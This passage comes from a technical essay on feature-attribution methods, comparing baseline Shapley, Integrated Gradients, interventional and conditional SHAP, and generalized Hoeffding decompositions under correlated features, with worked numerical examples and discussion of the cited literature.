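Sundararajan and Najmi identify one further axiom for each method. Demand monotonicity, which selects baseline Shapley, requires that if f never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its score. Proportionality, which selects Integrated Gradients, requires that if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. The table shows what each method does where the other's axiom applies, with a baseline of (0, 0).

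| Function | Input | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (0.9, 1) | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.9 and 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1.1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

For the cube, Integrated Gradients respects the 5 to 1 ratio of the inputs and baseline Shapley does not. For the minimum, raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output, yet Integrated Gradients lowers the score of x₁ from 0.9 to 0, because it gives all the credit to whichever feature is smaller. (Sundararajan and Najmi print baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1). Their own definition gives 0.5 and 0.5.)

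Neither axiom is as compelling as the requirement that unused features get zero credit. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for a model's features. Their better argument for Integrated Gradients is that it divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, while baseline Shapley gives x₁ half, which they consider naive.

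But exponents depend on how we measure a feature. Let x₁ be the price of flooring per square meter and x₂ the side of a square room, so that x₁x₂² is the total cost. Integrated Gradients gives the side 2/3 of the cost at (1, 1). If the same model takes the room's area as its input instead, the cost is price times area, and the area gets 1/2. Affine scale invariance covers a change from meters to feet but not from length to area. Sun and Sundararajan note that baseline Shapley does not change under any rescaling that preserves the order of a feature's values. Anyone who regards side and area as the same information therefore has a reason to prefer baseline Shapley.

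The uniqueness proofs have also had problems. Sundararajan and Najmi took their results from the theory of cost sharing, in which the baseline is zero and costs never fall as demand rises. They extended these results to models by writing f as the difference of two nondecreasing functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that critics objected that results from cost sharing do not carry over to machine learning so easily. They therefore prove a new uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients that also covers ReLU networks. It replaces the symmetry and unused-feature axioms with the condition on negative scores.

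Sarpong and Commey object that every such characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. They are right about the class, since all the results concern methods with a single baseline point, but in the new version the path follows from proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method and suggest choosing axioms to suit the application.

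### What singles out the Hoeffding components

A Hoeffding decomposition does not have to divide x₁x₂² between the features at all. The condition that makes it unique, that each component averages to zero over each of its own features, says nothing about fairness but does depend on the distribution. If the features are independent with mean 0 and x₂ has variance s, then

x₁x₂² = s·x₁ + x₁(x₂² − s)

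The first term is the main effect of x₁ and the second is the interaction. With s = 1, the main effect at (1, 1) is 1 and the interaction is 0, so SHAP with this distribution gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. This is a third answer for the same function and input, with the same total of 1 to explain. For other values of s, the scores are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, which approach baseline Shapley's equal split as s goes to zero.

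*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, for continuous inputs, only one decomposition satisfies a short list of axioms, and it is the baseline decomposition that Fumagalli and colleagues describe. Its components, called synergies, are zero whenever any of their features is at its baseline value. Hoeffding's condition becomes the same condition when the distribution shrinks to a single point. For x₁x₂² with baseline (0, 0), the whole function is one synergy, with no main effects.

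Whatever the distribution or baseline, a decomposition reports each interaction whole, so the analyst does not have to decide how to divide it.

### Dividing an interaction

*Distributing Synergy Functions* treats baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients as two policies for dividing the same synergies among inputs. Baseline Shapley divides them equally, while Integrated Gradients divides them according to the inputs' exponents. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two broad families of policies, all of which satisfy efficiency.

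The Weber set generalizes the random order of arrival by letting some orders be more likely than others. Each feature still gets the amount it adds on average. If x₁ arrives first with probability p in the running example, the scores at (1, 1) are 2 − p and p. Shapley's rule is the case p = 1/2.

The Harsanyi set generalizes the equal split of dividends by allowing any nonnegative weights that add up to 1 within each set of features. It contains every rule in the Weber set, because those rules give each dividend to whichever member of its set arrives last in a random order, so each member's weight is its probability of arriving last. With three or more features, some rules in the Harsanyi set are not in the Weber set. For example, an analyst could give the whole dividend of {1, 2} to feature 1, that of {2, 3} to feature 2 and that of {1, 3} to feature 3. No random order can produce these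 weights, because feature 1 would have to arrive after feature 2, feature 2 after feature 3, and feature 3 after feature 1.

Equal treatment is easiest to defend when we know nothing that distinguishes the features. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that a uniform distribution over orders has the highest entropy, so using it requires the fewest assumptions. When we do know something, other rules can be more sensible. In 2020, Frye and colleagues proposed choosing the probabilities of the orders to reflect the causal structure among the features.

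Another alternative, proportional marginal effects, divides variance instead of a single prediction. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, all features are normally distributed with variance 1, and an unused third feature has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ and none with x₂. Shapley's rule gives the three features 34%, 50% and 16% of the variance. Proportional marginal effects give them 50%, 50% and 0%. By Shapley's theorem, proportional marginal effects must break at least one of the four axioms, but many users would accept that so that an unused feature gets no share.

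Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that efficiency is the only axiom an explanation needs, because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained. But efficiency alone is too weak, since it would let us give x₁ the entire output of every model. An analyst still needs a reason for dividing interactions in a particular way, and that reason has to come from the question they are using the scores to answer.

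### Inputs that are functions

When the input is a function, we have to choose between whole features and small steps. A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as the temperature along a rod now to the temperature a minute later. It reads its input at grid points, but the same trained network accepts both coarse and fine grids. Ordinary Shapley values treat each grid point as a player, so halving the spacing along the rod doubles the number of players and changes the cooperative game.

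*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) treats every location as a player instead. A coalition is then a region, and the explanation is a density whose integral over any region is that region's score. Aumann and Shapley developed their theory for games like this, with a continuum of players, but not every such game has a well-defined value.

To get one that does, Stiller and colleagues cover the domain with finitely many smooth masks that add up to 1 everywhere. If a region contains 30% of a mask's mass, that mask's part of the input moves 30% of the way from the baseline to its actual value. The game therefore depends on a region only through a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per mask. If the network is continuously differentiable as a map between functions, the game has a unique Aumann-Shapley value, which amounts to applying Integrated Gradients to the masks.

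They prove that the Fourier neural operator, a standard architecture, is smooth enough under two conditions. The activation function must be infinitely differentiable and equal 0 at 0, which allows tanh and GELU but not ReLU. The input functions must also have more than k/2 square-integrable derivatives, where k is the number of spatial dimensions, so one derivative is enough for a rod and two for a surface or a solid.

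Under these conditions, ordinary Shapley values converge to the Aumann-Shapley value. As we divide the domain into smaller cells and treat each cell as a player, the total score of any fixed region approaches the integral of the density over it. As with the small steps in x₁x₂², this happens because each mask's mass is spread over more and more players. When the players arrive in random order, nearly the same fraction of every mask's mass has therefore arrived at any given point.

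This theorem assumes that the masks stay fixed as the cells shrink. In practice, OperatorSHAP trains a second network to predict the density, using new masks at each resolution so that every grid point is either fully on or fully off. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly cover this procedure.

How the input is masked can change the attributions. For example, an operator might multiply the average of u over the left half of a rod by the average of u² over the right half, where u is 1 everywhere and the baseline is 0. With one fixed mask for each half, and ignoring the narrow strip where the masks overlap, the game is x₁x₂² again, so the left and right halves get 1/3 and 2/3. If each grid point is either on or off, u² always equals u, so each half gets 1/2 however fine the grid is.

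Integrated Gradients came close to the ordinary Shapley values for many of the operators that Stiller and colleagues trained. On a grid of 64 points, its median correlation with precise estimates of those values was 0.999 for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, but only 0.729 for the shallow water equations. Stiller and colleagues say Integrated Gradients did well on most of the equations because the games were close to additive. For an additive function, only one attribution satisfies the axioms.

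Integrated Gradients failed when the output was a yes-or-no decision, equal to 1 if the prediction was closer to its value for the actual input than to its value for the baseline, and 0 otherwise. This output has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so every score was zero and the scores did not add up to the change from 0 to 1. Ordinary Shapley values do not use slopes, so they still divide that change among the grid points.

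## What stands in for a missing feature

The biggest choice in turning a trained model into a game is whether to draw the missing features independently of the known values (interventional) or conditional on them (conditional). Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use the interventional version by default, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* treats the choice as unsettled. When features are correlated, the two versions can give different answers even about which features a model uses.

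### Following the model

Lundberg and Lee used the interventional version only as an approximation, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is the right definition and that efforts to "improve" it are misguided. They distinguish an applicant's actual properties from the numbers someone enters into the model. An applicant's income and savings may affect each other, but typing a different income into the model doesn't change the savings field. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should therefore hold them fixed and average the model's output over the other inputs as they vary in the whole data set, which gives the interventional average.

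This argument does not depend on how income and savings are related in the world. But it also does not show what would happen if the applicant really earned more, since savings might then rise too. Predicting that requires a causal model of the features themselves.

A model that ignores one of its inputs shows the main failure of the conditional version. Let x₁ and x₂ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let f(x) = x₁. Someone who knows only x₂ expects x₁ to be ρx₂. The conditional values are therefore 0 with nothing known, x₁ with the first feature known, ρx₂ with the second known, and x₁ with both. Averaging over the two orders gives

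φ₁(x) = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and φ₂(x) = ρx₂/2

The unused feature, x₂, gets a nonzero score at almost every input, and the score of x₁ varies with x₂. The decomposition behind these scores has main effects x₁ and ρx₂, with an interaction of −ρx₂, although f is additive and does not contain x₂. Conditional SHAP therefore does not preserve which features f uses or whether f is additive. Interventional SHAP gives the first feature a score of x₁ and the second a score of 0, in line with the recovery theorem for additive models.

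### Following the data

The reply is that x₂ carries information about the output, and ρx₂/2 measures that information. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the best case for this view in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Training shapes a model's behavior only on inputs like those in the data. Two models that agree on all such inputs are interchangeable in use, and conditional SHAP gives them the same scores because it evaluates them only on those inputs. As a model approaches the best possible predictor, v(S) approaches the best prediction possible from the features in S. The scores then describe how informative each feature is about the real outcome.

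Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They retrained the forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the accuracies. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the single original forest. In another experiment, two neural networks predicted income from census data and gave the same answer for 98.5% of people. The interventional importance of sex was zero in the second network, but the conditional scores were similar for both. Frye and colleagues see the zero as a failure to reveal bias. Janzing and colleagues could answer that the second network does not respond to the sex field and that its bias comes through other features. Both descriptions are correct, so an auditor needs to know whether a score is interventional or conditional.

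The conditional version is much harder to compute with continuous features than it was for the ten drugs. If no two rows of the data share a value, the only row that matches x on any feature is x itself. The estimate of v(S) is then f(x) for every nonempty S, and all the features get equal scores whatever the model does. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove that one remedy Frye and colleagues propose can have the same problem. The remedy trains a second network to predict f's output from partial inputs, and the function with the lowest training error is again the average over matching rows. Strong regularization can prevent this. Work continues on better estimates, for example in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses large pretrained models for tables.

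For tree models, the older "path-dependent" version of TreeSHAP is a substitute that needs less computation and takes its averages from the trees. However, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that it estimates neither value function and can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same f.

### Two models that agree on the data

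Interventional SHAP has trouble when features are almost copies of each other. Let ρ = 0.9999 and compare the model x₁ with

f(x) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) = 11x₁ − 10x₂

The difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)), or about 0.014. The two models' outputs therefore differ by about 0.14 in root mean square, while the outputs themselves have a standard deviation of about 1. If the training labels contained noise with variance 1, the choice between the models would change the mean squared error by only 0.02. Their scores at (1, 1) are:

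| Model | Output | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 1 | 11 and −10 | 0.501 and 0.499 |

The interventional scores reflect a real difference between the functions. If x₂ alone drops from 1 to 0, the first model still returns 1 and the second returns 11. But inputs like (1, 0) practically never occur. The conditional scores barely distinguish the models, and they don't show that the first one ignores x₂.

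Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) turn this contrast into a general theorem in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They treat an attribution method as an operator that maps a model to its attribution functions. They measure a function's size by its root mean square over the data distribution P, which is the L²(P) norm. An operator is bounded if the scores' size never exceeds a fixed multiple of the model's size. Because SHAP is linear in f, boundedness also limits how much the scores can change when the model changes slightly.

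The conditional operator is bounded, and for Shapley values the total mean square of the scores is at most the variance of f. Suppose we reveal the features one at a time in some order and record the change in the best prediction of f at each step. These changes are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of f. Each feature's Shapley score is the average of its changes over all orders, and averaging cannot increase the total mean square. In the example, adding 10(x₁ − x₂) to the model changes each conditional score by only about 0.07 in root mean square.

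The interventional operator has no such guarantee on L²(P) and may not be well defined there. Suppose two features always lie within 1 of each other, and a model returns 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between 5 and 6, and 0 otherwise. On every input that can occur, this model matches one that always returns 0. If each of those ranges has probability 0.1, an input with x₁ = 0.5 gets interventional scores of 0.05 and −0.05 under the first model, but 0 and 0 under the second. L²(P) treats the two models as the same function, so it does not determine which scores to assign.

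When every combination is possible in principle, the operator is well defined but can be unbounded. Miroshnikov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, which any nonzero correlation between two normal features meets. Suppose a model returns 1 when x₁ exceeds a and x₂ is between −1 and 0, and returns 0 otherwise. As a grows, x₂ values in that range become vanishingly rare among inputs with x₁ above a, because the correlation shifts x₂ away from 0. But the interventional average with x₁ known is still 0.34 for all of those inputs, because 34% of all x₂ values are in that range. When a is large, nearly all of those inputs therefore get scores of about 0.17 for x₁ and −0.17 for x₂, even though the model returns 0 for them. By raising a, we can make the scores as large as we like relative to the model's outputs.

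The interventional operator is stable if we also compare the models on mixed inputs, which combine values from different rows. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that it is bounded under a measure that includes these inputs. Whether its instability on L²(P) is a defect therefore depends on whether a model's behavior on mixed inputs matters. Interventional components are also unstable on L²(P), because they are computed from the same averages.

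### Rankings of correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning correlated within a group. Everything depends on the definitions. Each model assigns every feature one nonnegative importance, such as the average size of its SHAP score, and a ranking is

- faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model,
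- stable if it is the same for every model in the class,
- complete if it decides every pair.

The only other assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, the class contains two models that rank them in opposite orders. The proof is that a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models.

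So the theorem assumes the disagreement between models instead of deriving it from correlation. A separate argument shows that disagreement is to be expected when exchanging two features leaves the expected loss unchanged and the class allows a model's inputs to be exchanged. Every model that gives the two features unequal importance then has a twin with equal loss and the opposite order of importance. This argument does not use correlation, but correlation allows the twins to differ more. For example, if the target is (x₁ + x₂)/2, the models x₁ and x₂ are twins. Both are almost perfect when ρ = 0.9999. When ρ = 0, both are as bad as always predicting the mean, so sensible training would not produce them.

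Switching to conditional SHAP does not avoid the result when the features have equal causal effects. This is compatible with the stability theorem, because a small change can reverse the ranking of two close scores. For the model x₁ with ρ = 0.9999, the conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ have root mean squares of 0.50015 and 0.49995. The model x₂ swaps these values, which reverses the ranking but changes each value by only 0.0002.

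The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. It proposes averaging the importances over at least 25 retrained models. This reduces reversals to below 1%, but the ranking is no longer complete because equivalent features are tied. The average describes the models that the training procedure tends to produce, which may be what a scientist wants, but a rejected applicant was judged by only one of those models. The theorem does not show that the scores for a single fixed network are wrong. It applies to rankings based on any measure of importance, including the variances of Hoeffding components.

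### Inputs that never occur

To compute the interventional score of x₁ at (1, 1), SHAP evaluates the model at inputs such as (1, −0.5), where the model 11x₁ − 10x₂ returns 16. In the data, a gap of 1.5 between the two features is more than 100 standard deviations. Training does nothing to ensure that a neural network's output is sensible at such a point, but SHAP still uses that output in the score.

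Frye and colleagues measured the consequences on artificial data with 20 features. In almost all the points, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1, but in 1% of them the first five features had the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, identified all of these unusual points. An explanation counted as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Interventional SHAP failed in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds when there was more, whereas conditional SHAP failed far less often. Interventional SHAP mixes features from different points, which creates new outliers, so its averages no longer show what makes the original point unusual. The test favors conditional SHAP in one way, because it defines the correct answer by how the data were generated rather than by how the forest works.

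People can also exploit impossible inputs to hide what a model relies on. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that SHAP can give a sensitive feature, such as race, no credit even when a classifier is based entirely on it.

Conditional scores are harder to manipulate than interventional ones, but it can still be done. Yeh and colleagues prove that if two models may differ more where data are sparser, their conditional values at a given x can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen when the known values are rare, because the conditional average then covers only rare inputs. The bound proved by Miroshnikov and colleagues still holds, because it concerns the average over all inputs. In a test on census data, Yeh and colleagues altered a network while keeping more than 99% of its test predictions the same. The conditional importance of sex fell by more than half, and its interventional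 importance fell further.

Some software draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features. The starting point is then no longer the average output. For x₁ + x₁x₂ with correlation ρ, the scores add up to the output's difference from 0 instead of from ρ. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated explanations of this kind the clearest in its study. Those ratings support using the method only if clear explanations are also accurate, and the method produces even more impossible inputs.

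### Whether the purpose decides

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. A bank's customer wants to know about the bank's model, so the interventional version fits. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about any particular model and wants every informative gene to get credit, so the other version fits.

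They tested the first case with a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed, because an interventional score in a linear model is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average.

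For the second case, they used real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. But interventional scores worked about as well when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. This weakens the scientific case for conditional SHAP. Fitting the elastic net also took only seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

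Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then included body mass index in the explanation. Conditional SHAP gave it credit although the model did not use it. Such credit could help to detect a model that relies on a protected attribute through other features, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the model computes. Questions about a network's structure concern what the model computes, so by Chen and colleagues' criterion interventional SHAP is the right version for them, even though it uses impossible inputs.

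### Compromises

A natural compromise keeps the interventional average but leaves out the impossible inputs. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) choose a region Z that contains most of the data and average only over the mixed inputs that fall inside it. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ.

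One test of ManifoldShap used the model f(x) = x₁, with a correlation of 0.85 between x₁ and the unused feature x₂. The unused feature got the larger score for none of the inputs with interventional SHAP, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional SHAP. Changing the model outside a region containing 99.9% of the data raised the share to more than 50% for interventional SHAP but only to about 10% for ManifoldShap.

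The drawback depends on how closely the features are related. With ρ = 0.9999, let Z be the strip where x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 0.05. Fixing x₂ = 1 restricts x₁ to values between 0.95 and 1.05, so its average is about 1. The unused feature then scores about 0.5 at (1, 1), the same as with conditional SHAP. Widening Z reduces this score but brings back inputs that were absent from the model's training data. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

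Yeh and colleagues instead multiply the model's output at each mixed input by the probability density of the data there, so that rare inputs count for little. But the scores then explain the product of f and the density. Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent standard normal features and f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f exactly. The product therefore depends only on x₂, and x₁ scores zero everywhere even though it is the only feature the model uses.

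Miroshnikov and colleagues avoid the conflict by treating each group of dependent features as a single player. If the groups are independent of one another, their interventional and conditional values are the same. In the example, the pair {x₁, x₂} scores 1 at (1, 1) for both models under both value functions. The explanation is stable, but it no longer shows how the model uses the two features within the pair.

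### Choosing the baseline

Even with independent features, the analyst has to choose a baseline, and this choice changes both the components and the scores. With the reference point (0, c), x₁ + x₁x₂ has the components (1 + c)x₁ and x₁(x₂ − c), which are the two terms of the earlier rewriting. Setting c therefore means choosing which value of x₂ counts as normal.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the baseline should depend on the question being asked. Analysts often use the average input or a random sample of the data for convenience. To explain why an output differs from the typical output, Hentschel instead compares it with real observations for which the model's output is close to its average.

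The example is f(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and standard normal. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input (0, 0) is 1. The model is additive, so each score is the feature's term minus that term's average over the baseline. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, the scores are as follows.

| Baseline | Average output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
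|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| All the data | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Observations with outputs near 2 | 2 | −1.44 | 0.44 | −1 |

With the average input as the baseline, there is no difference to explain, even though the output is well below average. The other two baselines give the same difference but divide it differently among the features. Most inputs have x₁ near 0 and need a high x₂ to reach an output of 2, so x₂ averages about 0.56 among the selected observations. A lender could use the same method to compare a rejected applicant with applicants near the approval threshold, which would answer the applicant's question better than a comparison with everyone.

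Selecting the baseline images by the network's outputs, rather than at random, also gives the same scores every time for a given network and training set. Hentschel trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits and explained its outputs with different random baselines of 100 images. The scores varied by about 10% of their typical size, and the ten most important pixels overlapped by about 92% between two baselines.

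Hentschel notes that this does not make the mixed inputs realistic. It can even make independent features dependent. In the example, x₁ and x₂ are independent in the data, but among inputs with an output of exactly 2, x₂ must equal 2 − (x₁ − 1)². The two main effects then have a correlation of −1, because each varies while their sum stays constant. The variance of f is zero on this baseline, so the variances of the main effects can no longer add up to it.

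## What correlated features do to the Hoeffding decomposition

When features are correlated, the two versions of SHAP give different results. Hoeffding's formula also no longer produces components with all their usual properties, so statisticians have had to decide which properties to keep.

A product is enough to show what goes wrong. Let f(x) = x₁x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The average output is ρ. Someone who knows x₁ expects x₂ to be ρx₁ and the output to be ρx₁². Hoeffding's alternating sum then gives

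- constant: ρ
- main effects: ρ(x₁² − 1) and ρ(x₂² − 1)
- interaction: x₁x₂ − ρx₁² − ρx₂² + ρ

These terms add up to f, but the interaction is not pure. A pure interaction would average to zero for any given x₁, but this one averages −ρ³(x₁² − 1). Because x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the expected output given x₁ already includes part of the main effect of x₂. The formula counts that part twice, so the interaction has to subtract the excess. The variances of the components also no longer add up to the variance of f. With ρ = 0.5, each of the three varying components has a variance of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, while the variance of f is 1.25.

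### Hierarchical orthogonality

The usual repair is to ask for less. Hoeffding's components are all orthogonal to one another, whereas hierarchical orthogonality only requires each component to be orthogonal to functions of fewer of its own features. For every set S, every smaller set T inside S and every function g of the features in T (with finite variance),

E[ f_S(X) · g(X_T) ] = 0

Equivalently, f_S averages to zero given the values of any proper subset of its features, so every interaction is pure. The two main effects may still be correlated, because neither feature set contains the other. If the features are independent, the condition reduces to Hoeffding's.

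Ferrere and colleagues trace the idea to Charles Stone's 1994 work on estimating functions with splines, and credit Jianhua Huang with making it explicit in 1998. In 2007 Giles Hooker restated it as the problem of finding, among all sums of components that satisfy the condition, the one closest to f in mean squared error. Hooker called the result the generalized functional ANOVA, which is also known as the generalized Hoeffding decomposition.

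With two features, the problem comes down to a pair of equations, which Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, solve by iteration:

f₁(x₁) + E[ f₂(X₂) | x₁ ] = E[ f(X) | x₁ ] − E[f(X)]

f₂(x₂) + E[ f₁(X₁) | x₂ ] = E[ f(X) | x₂ ] − E[f(X)]

The second term on the left is the part that Hoeffding's formula counts twice. For the product, the right-hand sides are ρ(x₁² − 1) and ρ(x₂² − 1), so we can try main effects of the form a(x₁² − 1) and a(x₂² − 1). Given x₁, the second feature has mean ρx₁ and variance 1 − ρ², so x₂² − 1 averages ρ²(x₁² − 1). Both equations then reduce to a + ρ²a = ρ, and the main effects are

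f₁(x₁) = ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x₁² − 1) and f₂(x₂) = ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x₂² − 1)

The interaction is what remains after subtracting these and the constant ρ from x₁x₂. With ρ = 0.5, the coefficient a is 0.4. The iteration starts from Hoeffding's value of 0.5 for the first feature, gives 0.375 for the second, then 0.406 and 0.398, and converges to 0.4.

The decomposition thus gives a pure product two quadratic main effects. The curve for x₁ is U-shaped if ρ is positive, an upside-down U if ρ is negative, and flat if ρ is 0, although f is the same in all three cases. When x₁ and x₂ tend to move together, their product behaves rather like a square, and the constant plus the two main effects is the additive function closest to f on such data. But the curve does not show how the model responds to x₁ alone, because with x₂ fixed the output is a straight line in x₁.

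Correlation also reduces the interaction's share of the variance of f. This share is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))², which is 100% for independent features, 36% at ρ = 0.5 and about 1% at ρ = 0.9.

Chastaing and colleagues test their method on x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated features, and give x₁x₂ minus its mean as the exact interaction. This is wrong, because that term still contains quadratic main effects and so violates their own condition. They estimated the interaction's share of the variance at 17%, while the formula implies 22%. They attribute the gap to estimation error, but the correct share must be below 22%, because the main effects absorb part of the product. With zero correlation the formula is correct, and their estimate matched its value of 25%.

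### When the decomposition exists and is unique

This only helps if the equations have exactly one solution. If two columns of a data set are identical, the model x₁ can equally well be written as x₂ or any mixture of the two, and the data don't determine which main effect is right. Every theorem in this area therefore assumes a limit on how strongly the features depend on one another.

Chastaing and colleagues require a positive number M such that, however we split the features into two groups, the joint density is at least M times the product of the two groups' densities. With two features, this means the data must be a mixture in which the features are drawn independently for a share M of the inputs. They can depend on each other in any way for the rest, as long as each feature has the same distribution in both parts. For example, if income and savings were paired at random for one applicant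 in ten, the condition would hold with M = 0.1 no matter how closely the two were linked for everyone else.

Under this condition, every function with finite variance has exactly one hierarchically orthogonal decomposition. The proof uses an inequality that limits how much the components can cancel. With δ = 1 − √(1 − M), the mean square of the components' sum is at least δ^(2^d − 1) times the total of their mean squares. The difference between two decompositions of f is a decomposition of zero, and by the inequality all its components must be zero, so the decomposition is unique. For independent features, M = δ = 1 and the inequality becomes an equality. With two features and M = 0.5, the bound is already weak, allowing the components' total mean square to be about 40 times that of f.

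Correlated normal features do not meet this condition for any nonzero ρ. If ρ is positive, inputs with a very high x₁ and a very low x₂ are so much rarer than under independence that the ratio of the two densities falls toward zero. The product example needs the more general theorem of Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*. They make two assumptions:

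- Two groups of features share no information beyond the features they have in common. This rules out identical columns, and more generally any feature that is an exact function of others.
- A certain matrix is positive definite. It has a row and a column for each of the 2^d sets of features, with 1 on the diagonal. The entry for sets A and B is minus the largest correlation between a function of A and a function of B, after excluding anything that their common features could explain.

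For two normal features, the largest correlation between a function of one and a function of the other is |ρ|. The matrix is positive definite whenever |ρ| is below 1, so the decomposition of the product exists and is unique. The theorem also covers some distributions in which certain combinations of feature values are impossible. For example, if two features are uniformly distributed over a triangle in which x₁ never exceeds x₂, the largest such correlation is 1/2.

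The second assumption made by Il Idrissi and colleagues becomes harder to satisfy as features are added, although they describe their assumptions as very mild. For three normal features whose pairwise correlations all equal a positive r, the matrix contains a 3 × 3 block with 1 on the diagonal and −r elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue of that block is 1 − 2r, so the assumption fails once r reaches 0.5, a common level of correlation in real data. This theorem then no longer guarantees that the decomposition exists, though it may still exist because the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

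Their proof builds the space of possible components for each set A, starting with the smallest sets. It takes all functions of the features in A and keeps those that are orthogonal to every component of the smaller sets. The alternating sum then works again if we replace the expected output given x_A with the sum of all components that involve only features in A. This replaces an orthogonal projection with an oblique one, like a shadow cast at an angle instead of straight down. For the product, replacing ρ + ρ(x₁² − 1) with ρ + a(x₁² − 1) removes the double counting.

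Il Idrissi and colleagues also point out that using orthogonal functions at each step is a choice. Other choices lead to other decompositions, so the decomposition is unique only given hierarchical orthogonality.

### A basis for each component

These theorems show that the components exist but give no formula for them. Ferrere and colleagues found an exact formula for categorical features. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) treats the special case of yes-or-no features, where the idea is easiest to see. If the features are independent and their values equally likely, the interaction of two features is always a multiple of the XOR pattern, which is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ. If the features are dependent, we divide each entry of the pattern by the probability of that combination. Suppose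 the features agree 75% of the time and each is 1 half the time. The entries are then in the ratio 1 to −3, and the average within each row is 0.75 · 1 − 0.25 · 3 = 0, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. For AND, the interaction changes from 0.25 where the features agree and −0.25 where they differ to 0.125 and −0.375.

The categorical formula gives a unique answer only if every combination of categories has positive probability. Otherwise several decompositions satisfy the condition, and Ferrere and colleagues prefer simple ones. They acknowledge in the 2025 paper that nobody has found a canonical choice.

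For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues assume that the inputs fill a box, which we can rescale so that every feature runs from −1 to 1, and that the joint density p stays between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂, throughout the box. The sign patterns give way to Legendre polynomials, a standard family that starts with x, 3x² − 1 and 5x³ − 3x (up to scale). Each of these integrates to zero over the interval from −1 to 1, and so does the product of any two different ones. For a set S, choose one polynomial φ for each feature in S, multiply them, and divide by the density p_S of those features:

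ξ_S(x) = Π over j in S of φ_j(x_j) / p_S(x_S)

Dividing by the density p_S makes ξ_S hierarchically orthogonal, which means that its product with any function of only some of the features in S has expected value zero. To compute this expected value, we integrate the product against p_S, which cancels the denominator. At least one feature in S does not appear in the second function, and the polynomial for that feature integrates to zero.

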